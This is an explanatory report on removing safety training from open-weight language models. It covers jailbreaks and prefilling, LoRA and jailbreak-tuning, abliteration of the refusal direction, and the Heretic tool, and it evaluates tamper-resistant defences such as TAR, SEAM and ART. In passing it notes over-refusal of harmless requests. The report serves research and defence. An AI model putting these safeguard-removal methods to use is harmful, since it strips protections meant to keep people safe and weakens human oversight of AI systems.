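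| Attack | Does it work on a hosted model? | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | Often | Filter requests and answers, patch the model, ban the user |
| Many tries or unusual sampling settings | Sometimes | Limit the number of requests and fix the settings |
| String computed from an open model's weights | Sometimes, if it carries over to the hosted model | Filter requests and answers |
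| Prefilling | Only if the host accepts partly written answers | Reject them, or filter what the model writes next |

Attackers can also build up a jailbreak over the course of a conversation. Cisco tested this on open-weight models, and ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports success rates from 25.86% for a very small Gemma model to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2.

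Hosts don't always use the controls they have. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro entirely through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct request, but prefilling succeeded 99.6% of the time, as did a prompt that claimed special authority for the user. A jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on 100% of requests without changes and took about 15 minutes to use. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could have blocked prefilling in its API and tested the new model against the jailbreak that was already public.

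Other hosts do much better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably across chemical, biological and cyber requests on four leading models. It found no such jailbreak for less than about $14,000 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

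## Removing safety training by changing the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can permanently remove its refusals in two main ways. They can fine-tune the model on answers it would normally refuse to give, or they can suppress the internal signal that leads it to refuse, a method called abliteration. By mid-2024 researchers had done both to 70-billion-parameter models for less than $5 of computing. Since then, the skill required has changed more than the cost, because abliteration no longer requires understanding how a model works inside.

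### Why a few examples are enough

Because safety fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, further training has to change only its habit of refusing.

The way fine-tuning adjusts weights helps explain why so little of it is needed to remove safety training. Fine-tuning software shows the model an example answer and adjusts the weights to make each token more likely. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a model nearly always refuses, so it gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.01, but gives each later word a probability of 0.9 once the answer is under way. The push is then 0.99 on the first word and 0.1 on each of the others. Fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest on the choice between refusing and answering, while the weaker pushes mostly reinforce what the model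 would have done anyway. Real training is more complicated because every token depends on the same weights, but this fits the finding that safety fine-tuning acts mainly on the first few tokens.

Training a model on examples about fraud can also make it answer questions about weapons, probably because refusals on different subjects share much of the same small internal mechanism. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, cite an experiment in which another team trained a model to be less toxic, then undid the change by rescaling a small number of weights. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up about 3% of a model's parameters and are largely separate from the ones that make it useful. Newer models may spread safety more widely across their weights.

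### From $200 to $2.50

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the refusals from what was then the most capable open-weight model, using one rented chip and less than $200. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's grids of weights, the new grid is

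*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers. If *B* has 4 columns and *A* has 4 rows, they hold 8,000 between them, so there is far less to train.

The original Llama 2-Chat refused 78.9% of 783 harmful requests, and the modified version refused three, or 0.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 62% to 63%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a rambling and useless answer would have counted as compliance, but the gap in refusals is too large for this to explain much of it. They did not release the modified weights, and they urged Meta to reconsider releasing powerful models.

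Meta released Llama 3 the following spring, and Palisade Research, where Ladish also worked on such attacks, repeated the exercise. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, dated about three weeks before the release of Llama 3.1, reports the results:

| Model | Time with standard fine-tuning | Cost | Time with the fastest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 | 1 minute |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 | 30 minutes |

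The 50-cent figure therefore applies to the small model, which Volkov also modified in half an hour on Google's free computing service.

These prices cover only chip rental. They leave out the thousands of example answers Palisade already had from earlier projects and the staff who knew how to use them. The price still fell steeply from 2023, and Volkov says removing safety training took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Other people don't have to repeat the work, because an attacker can share the trained addition with anyone who already has a copy of Llama 3. That file takes up less than 100 megabytes, while the full weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

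Volkov found that the modified models lost little performance on multiple-choice tests and had attack success rates close to those of the best published jailbreaks. Volkov gave weaker evidence on the quality of the harmful answers, reporting that they looked reasonable "to the naked eye".

### Jailbreak-tuning

In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI used the StrongREJECT test on four models before and after fine-tuning. The test gives a refusal a score of 0 and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are, up to a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were closed models that their developers let customers fine-tune. The fourth was DeepSeek's open-weight R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers tried ordinary jailbreaks on the full R1 but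 did not fine-tune it.

All four models initially refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After fine-tuning, all of them scored above 80%.

The method, *jailbreak-tuning*, combines the two kinds of attack. The researchers add a jailbreak phrase to the harmful requests in the training examples, then use the same phrase in new requests to the trained model. Training makes the model much more susceptible to the phrase. The researchers suspect this works because it concentrates all the training on one weak point, but they don't have a full explanation.

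*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) compared ten combinations of training and prompting. The most effective combination used phrases that set the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, and it brought every model close to the maximum score. GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 after ordinary training on harmful examples. Several strong jailbreak prompts, used without any training, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. In further tests on two small open-weight models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, training on as few as ten harmful examples removed refusals almost entirely.

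OpenAI checked customers' training data for harmful material, as did Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues got past the checks by hiding harmful examples among many harmless ones. A training run on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours, compared with about 15 minutes for a small open model. The whole process took less than an hour for GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest fine-tunable model, including ten minutes of an engineer's time.

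In February, Murphy and colleagues had noted that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models. Nobody can impose such a filter on every copy of an open-weight model like R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The comparison includes only closed models that companies chose to open to fine-tuning, and the one from Anthropic was a small model.

A damaged model can still get a high StrongREJECT score. One version of R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. They reported a lower-scoring version instead. On MMLU, three of the four OpenAI models they checked did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. None of these tests measures whether the harmful answers were correct.

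### The refusal direction

Abliteration doesn't require example answers or any training. It depends on a discovery by Arditi and colleagues about the signals inside a model.

As a language model processes a token, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which each layer reads and adds to. The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations, and averaged each set. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction:

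*r* = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

They calculated this difference at many points in the model and kept the one that controlled refusals best. To suppress the direction, they measured how far each activation extends along it and subtracted that part. If *r̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, an activation *x* becomes

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

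A toy model with two numbers in each activation shows why this can leave most behaviour unchanged. Suppose the first number measures how much a request is about chemistry, and the second is high when the model is about to refuse. The average activation is (3, 5) for harmful requests and (3, 1) for harmless ones, so *r* = (0, 4) and *r̂* = (0, 1). A harmful chemistry request at (6, 5) becomes (6, 0), and a request for a poem at (1, 1) becomes (1, 0). The model can still distinguish chemistry from poetry because the first number hasn't changed, but the second is now always 0, so it can't trigger a refusal.

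The result is worse if the two sets of requests also differ in some other way. Suppose most of the harmful examples were about chemistry, so that their average was (6, 5). The difference is now (3, 4) and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8), which mixes chemistry with refusal. Suppressing that direction moves the chemistry request from (6, 5) to about (1.4, −1.1), removing most of the information about its subject. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so suppressing one direction removes a much smaller share of it, but a badly chosen direction can still do damage.

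Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Suppressing the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding it to the activations made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This second result shows that the direction can cause refusals as well as accompany them.

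The researchers then edited the weights so that no layer could write anything along the direction. This has exactly the same effect as correcting the activations each time the model runs, but it is permanent and produces an ordinary model file that anyone can share. They estimated that the edit costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The success of the edit depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. The edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of test requests with Meta's default safety instructions in place, and to 62.9% without them. The second figure is the relevant one for open weights, because people running the model themselves can delete the system prompt.

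The refusal direction also helps explain how the computed strings that attackers add to prompts work. In one small Qwen model, such a string reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, whereas a random string of the same length had little effect. The computed string did this partly by shifting the model's attention from the request to the string. This result comes from one string on one model, but it suggests that some jailbreaks and abliteration interfere with the same signal.

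### How much quality is lost

Changing the weights to remove safety training usually lowers scores on standard tests only slightly. Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, against 79.9% for the original, and 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 91.2%. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently, by 2.3 percentage points for Llama 3 70B. The test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so the edit may have affected those answers more directly.

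Some edits badly damage a model's capabilities. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) found mostly small changes, but one automated tool, Heretic, lowered the 9-billion-parameter model Yi-1.5's score on GSM8K by 18.8 points. Another tool preserved the same model's score. Young found that a corrected version of one method removed more refusals from Gemma 4 but lowered its average score on capability tests by 21.4 points. A user who downloads an abliterated model at random may therefore get a noticeably worse one. But the best public versions Young tested stayed within one point of the originals on average.

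Like a jailbreak, abliteration raises a model's compliance much more than its skill. Young cites an experiment in which abliteration raised a model's unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 46% to 50%.

### One direction or several

Later research suggests that the single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who used training to search for directions that control refusal and found families of them that form many-sided cones. It also describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models have one signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks turned off the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal on. If abliteration often does the same, an abliterated model may still register that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

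*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although the safety-related ones resembled one another. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making it more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The paper's explanation is that all the directions share a common core, with extra parts that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

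These findings can be reconciled because a model can represent refusal in many ways even if suppressing one direction disables most of it, just as one main switch can cut power to many circuits. The original claim that one direction is enough to control refusal holds up fairly well for the models of 2024, but the stronger claim that refusal is represented by only one direction probably doesn't.

If refusals depend on one signal, a developer might try to prevent abliteration by training the model to keep refusing without that signal. Some defences use this approach, but an attacker can respond by removing several directions or by using a method that doesn't involve finding directions.

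### Whether newer models resist better

Heretic's developer says that the original kind of abliteration increasingly fails on recent models, and introduced Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) to replace it. ARA adjusts the weights so that the model's internal outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones. Young tested the claim on pairs of older and newer models from the same families, giving the software the same limited number of attempts on each. The table shows the percentage of 972 harmful requests that each model refused before editing, after a direction-based method that usually left the fewest refusals, and after ARA.

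| Older model → newer model | Unedited | Direction-based edit | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77 → 90 | 4 → 14 | 6 → 40 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88 → 89 | 45 → 40 | 27 → 1 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83 → 84 | 4 → 65 | 13 → 11 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56 → 74 | 7 → 4 | 5 → 4 |

The new OLMo model strongly resisted the direction-based edit but not ARA. The new Qwen model resisted ARA better than its predecessor, while the new Gemma model barely resisted it. Results varied so much by family and method that testing only one of each could have led to very different conclusions.

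Each result comes from a single run, and repeat runs on smaller models suggest that chance could easily move a figure by about 9 percentage points. The Olmo result is much too large to be explained by variation of that size, but it only measures resistance to a fixed amount of effort. A publicly available abliterated version of the same Olmo model refused only 0.7% of the requests, and one of the new Qwen model refused 1.4%. Somebody had already overcome whatever made these models harder to change, and an attacker only has to download the modified versions.

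### From 20 days to 90 minutes

According to Volkov, the first good public version of Llama 3 70B without refusals was an abliterated one, which appeared 20 days after Meta released the model in April 2024. Two years later, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Weidmann released Heretic on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025. Until then, someone who wanted to abliterate a model had to load its weights, find the refusal direction and write code to remove it. Heretic automates these steps and searches for the edit that removes the most refusals with the least change to the model's other behaviour.

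10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of the models on Hugging Face, found none labelled as products of Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. The average number of new uncensored models per month rose from about 89 in the 22 months before Heretic to about 338 in the four and a half months after. This wasn't only a few people producing more, since the number of people or groups making these models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

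The Financial Times tried the tool in May 2026. Its report, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, describes removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and needs at least 35 gigabytes of memory even when heavily compressed, so the process would be difficult on an ordinary laptop, but it is much easier with smaller models. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR that a $400 laptop was now enough to run such a tool.

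The newspaper and Alice also tested modified models. A modified Llama 3.3 answered questions about a biological toxin that the original had refused, and a modified Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details, among other things. These tests show convincingly that the refusals were gone. They are weaker evidence of danger, because one of the newspaper's examples was a toxin's lethal dose, the kind of fact found in reference books.

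Google replied that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models for safety before launch. That description is fair, but Google gave no reason to think it can prevent abliteration. GitHub said it allows code that could be used to develop malware or exploits because the code has educational value to security researchers. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently.

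None of these reports suggests that money was still the main obstacle. Lermen and colleagues spent $200 in 2023, which almost anyone with a serious plan to cause harm could already afford. Such a person might have lacked an engineer, but Heretic has largely removed the need for one.

### Counting the modified models

Published counts of modified models disagree, mostly because they count different things. NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News, compares the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face with the number in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure for July 2026 based on a wider set of tags. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of more than 700,000 models for uncensored ones, using machine learning to help identify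 them.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 600, rising to over 6,000 | WXXI News | Abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2024 and May 2026 |
| Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026 |
| 11,598 | Lin and colleagues | Models uncensored by any method, found by 2025 |
| 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | 10a Labs | Models uncensored by any method, January 2024 to early March 2026 |
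| Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads | Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Models made with Heretic, by its developer's count |

The tenfold increase NPR reported is the clearest sign of growth because both counts use the same label. It may overstate the overall growth in uncensored models, because some people who would once have fine-tuned a model now abliterate it instead.

Weidmann's figure of 3,500 by May is harder to reconcile with the others. The monthly rates from 10a Labs imply roughly 800 original Heretic models by early March 2026, so reaching 3,500 by May would have required a very sharp acceleration. Weidmann may have included repackaged copies, or 10a Labs may have missed many models. The 10a Labs count also has weaknesses, since it relied on a language model to sort the search results and nobody checked a sample by hand.

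Repackaged copies are the versions most people can run, because repackagers compress a model to fit on a home computer. Each original had 2.4 such copies on average, and three accounts had made 52% of all copies. One of these accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those models remain elsewhere. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks while thousands of other uncensored models stayed up.

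The 13 million downloads don't show how many people used the models. One person may download several models, or one model in several formats, and an automated system may fetch the same files repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal data because the public counts are less precise and don't remove duplicates in the same way. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers, and other sites distribute copies that Hugging Face doesn't count. 10a Labs found that 43% of applications built on uncensored models mentioned Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, in their documentation, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

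Average download counts are also misleading. Thirteen million downloads across 3,500 models comes to about 3,700 each, but a typical model probably has far fewer. Across Hugging Face, 0.035% of models account for 80% of downloads, according to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025). Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000. A few popular models probably matter more than the thousands of others.

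### What people want them for

Many users have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. Safety-trained models sometimes turn down harmless requests, which irritates people writing violent novels or asking blunt medical questions. Security researchers want help reproducing attacks so they can defend against them. Schwartz told NPR that such models can also help catch criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police might use them to simulate terrorist plots.

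Weidmann's reasons are partly political. In the NPR interview, Weidmann objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and argued that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". Because this argument is about who should control AI, it would apply even if abliterated models did some harm. Hunter worried about how eagerly the models respond. Hunter had seen some call a plan to build a bomb a great idea, which might encourage an isolated person to go further.

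Applications built with uncensored models give a rough idea of how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. It classified 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These figures rely on the same language-model sorting and exclude private use, which probably accounts for most use of these models. They also don't show whether the malicious tools worked or whether anyone used them to commit a crime.

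Companies now sell access to modified models, so customers do not have to run the models themselves. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and charges $0.20 or more per million input tokens for uncensored text models. Venice.ai also sells access to a model modified with Heretic. In September 2026, SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* described a company offering a modified version of GLM-5.3 through a web browser or an API. The company's co-founder said that defenders need to model attackers to "move as fast as possible".

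Paid services matter most for large models, which most people don't have the hardware to run themselves. They also place a host between the user and the weights again, and that host can apply the usual controls if it chooses. Abliteration.ai lets customers add their own content filters and says it is working on preventing violence, but SC Media reported that it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

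## Safeguards built to survive tampering

To protect an open-weight model against people who can change its weights, developers can either train it so that its refusals are hard to remove or keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. Independent testers have got past nearly every refusal-based safeguard they have tried. Keeping knowledge out has worked much better for facts about biology than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

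A tamper-resistant safeguard is designed to keep working after someone with the weights tries to remove it. None is likely to be permanent, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train the missing behaviour or knowledge back in. Researchers therefore measure how much effort removal takes, often by counting fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights.

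### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to make refusals last is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). TAR trains a model to keep refusing after an attack, whereas ordinary safety fine-tuning trains only its current behavior. In each round, the training software briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and measures whether the copy still tends to refuse. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will be more likely to keep refusing.

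Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the full objective. In plainer notation, training tries to minimise

*L*(θ) = average over simulated attacks of *H*(attack(θ)) + λ × *R*(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. *H* is high when the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. *R* measures damage to ordinary ability, using the model's predictions on harmless text and how far its internal signals on that text have drifted from the original's. The number λ sets how much the developer cares about that damage.

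Suppose two versions of a model both refuse 99% of harmful requests. After ten steps of harmful fine-tuning, the first refuses 5% and the second 80%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning would score them equally, but TAR would rate the second much higher. The weakness of TAR's objective is that it measures only the attacks the developer simulates. Kuo and colleagues used between 4 and 16 steps per simulated attack to train their own TAR models, so the objective did not measure how those models would behave after 1,000.

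### Models that break when someone retrains them

Wang and colleagues (2025) developed SEAM, a method for making *self-destructing* models. A SEAM model is supposed to lose its general ability as harmful fine-tuning proceeds, rather than resist the fine-tuning, so that the attacker ends up with a compliant but useless model.

The method works on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on some task. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient, which lowers the error. If *g*ₕ is the gradient for harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient for harmless ones, a step of harmful fine-tuning changes the error on harmless answers by about

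−η × (*g*ₕ · *g*ᵦ)

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. In a toy model with two weights, if *g*ₕ is (3, 4), *g*ᵦ is (−3, −4) and η is 0.01, their dot product is −25, and one harmful step raises the harmless error by about 0.25. If *g*ᵦ were (4, −3), at right angles to *g*ₕ, the dot product would be 0 and the step would leave the harmless error about the same. SEAM also includes a term that makes harmful answers less likely, and it trains on examples of refusals to keep the model stable.

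This defense works only against attackers who use gradients to train the model toward harmful behavior. It doesn't protect against abliteration, which edits the weights without computing a gradient, or prefilling, which doesn't change the weights at all.

### The first results did not last

Outside researchers soon found problems with TAR. The best-known critique is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper led by Xiangyu Qi. Kuo and colleagues cite it as showing that simple variations of a fine-tuning attack could defeat safeguards like TAR.

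*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Qi's team and a second group as finding that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged abilities unrelated to the safeguard. The paper left TAR out of its own experiments because the method was delicate and took a lot of compute.

Other defences showed the same pattern as TAR. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues which found that papers proposing a defence often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. The gap probably arises because developers usually test their own defence against a few attacks with fixed settings, whereas a real attacker can change the settings until something works.

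### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a protected model. TAR and SEAM are built on the assumption that harmful behaviour has to come from further training, but a model usually has the relevant knowledge already. The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with each safeguard, then attacked them with abliteration and with a single fixed prefilled opening. For three standard sets of harmful requests, the table gives the percentage that produced a harmful answer.

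| Test set | Added safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

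The paper summarises its results as a rise in the share of requests the models answered, from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from the smallest Llama model with TAR, and the 96% from SEAM on AdvBench. TAR on HarmBench is an exception to the starting figure, because that model answered 29% of the requests without any attack.

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. Part of the measured effect comes from repeated tries, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 different edits and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. But an attacker would need fewer. A single edit, chosen beforehand on separate requests, succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, one edit succeeded on only 8%, but five reached 90%.

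TAR's figures are hard to trust, even though they look stronger in the table. The paper reports that abliteration succeeded on 33% of HarmBench requests in one place and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same search. In a later experiment on the same size of Llama, abliterating a TAR model worked on 83% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 26% before. Differences in training may explain some of that, but developers can't rely on a safeguard whose protection varies so much between set-ups.

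TAR also made the model less capable, lowering its MMLU score to 47.4%, against 68.0% for ordinary Llama and 63.0% for SEAM. Some of the TAR model's resistance may come from being a worse model.

Prefilling had little effect in these tests, probably because the team used one generic opening. Such openings were also weak in FAR.AI's earlier study of 50 models. Prefilling worked better on smaller models, particularly when combined with abliteration. On the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, abliteration alone succeeded on 41% of BeaverTails requests, and adding prefilling raised this to 80%.

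*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a second study, presented at ICML 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It tested three small models: an ordinary Qwen3.5, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructing safeguard, and SafeLM, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other suppressed refusal inside the model. The attacks substantially increased harmful answers, and safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained brittle. The study recommends that developers test models separately against attacks on prompts, internal signals and weights before release, because a model's passing one kind of test is little evidence that it will pass the others.

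### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence, *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART), which applies TAR's basic idea to a different attack. At each training step, the software finds the refusal direction in every layer, then makes a copy of the model without the direction whose removal does the most damage. It calculates which weight change would make that copy worse at producing harmful answers and applies the change to the original model. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another safeguard.

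On Llama 3.1 8B, ART helped against abliteration but did not help against fine-tuning when used alone. The figures are again percentages of BeaverTails requests that produced harmful answers.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67 |

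The combination of TAR and ART did best overall, but abliteration still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. On a small Gemma model, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to TAR on the same model lowered those refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

ART trains against the removal of one direction at a time. Heretic's newer method, ARA, doesn't look for a refusal direction, so it might well get around this defence. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will probably require removing harmful knowledge, because a later attack can recover knowledge that is only suppressed.

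### Comparing defences on one scale

Most papers on tamper resistance use their own attacks, test questions and measures of damage, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models in a consistent way. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result, as measured by StrongREJECT.

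The benchmark also counts an attack configuration only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than 10% of its starting value. This excludes models that the attack has broken, which can still score high on StrongREJECT. For example, full fine-tuning aimed only at raising Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

With the limit in place, every one of the 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. The six malicious attacks on the weights ranked as follows:

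| Attack | Average harmfulness across models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against refusal | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

The winning attack was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning was small. Of the other three attacks, one manipulated the models' internal signals and had relatively mild effects on the larger models. The other two were kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, which still made the models somewhat more harmful, with little loss of ability. The nine attacks don't include abliteration, so the benchmark covers different weaknesses from the tests by Kuo and colleagues.

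None of the undefended models was clearly the most resistant to tampering. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Post-trained models were slightly harder to corrupt than base models in the Qwen3 family, but slightly easier in the Llama 3 family. The Llama difference seems to come from the post-trained models giving better answers, since both versions refused about equally often after tampering.

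Larger size didn't help much either. In a smaller set of experiments, harmful fine-tuning brought Llama 3 70B's StrongREJECT score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A more capable model can write a better harmful answer once it stops refusing, which raises its score.

Among the five ready-made defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for ordinary Llama. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% damage limit is calculated from this reduced score, so the limit doesn't account for the ability TAR lost during safety training. A developer choosing between defences should look at both the reduction in worst-case score and the MMLU-Pro score before tampering.

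Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings their inventors recommended:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two post-trained models.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to 7–9%, no better than guessing among ten options. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks still reached at least 0.70.
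- TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful and training was short. With tuned settings, Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the same approach left every model's harmfulness at 0.82 or higher. Such a defence might still help a company avoid accidentally weakening a model's refusals when fine-tuning it on company documents, but it would do very little against someone trying to remove them.

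### Filtering the training data

All the defences in TamperBench try to preserve refusals. Its makers left out methods meant to ensure that a model lacks certain knowledge, such as *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

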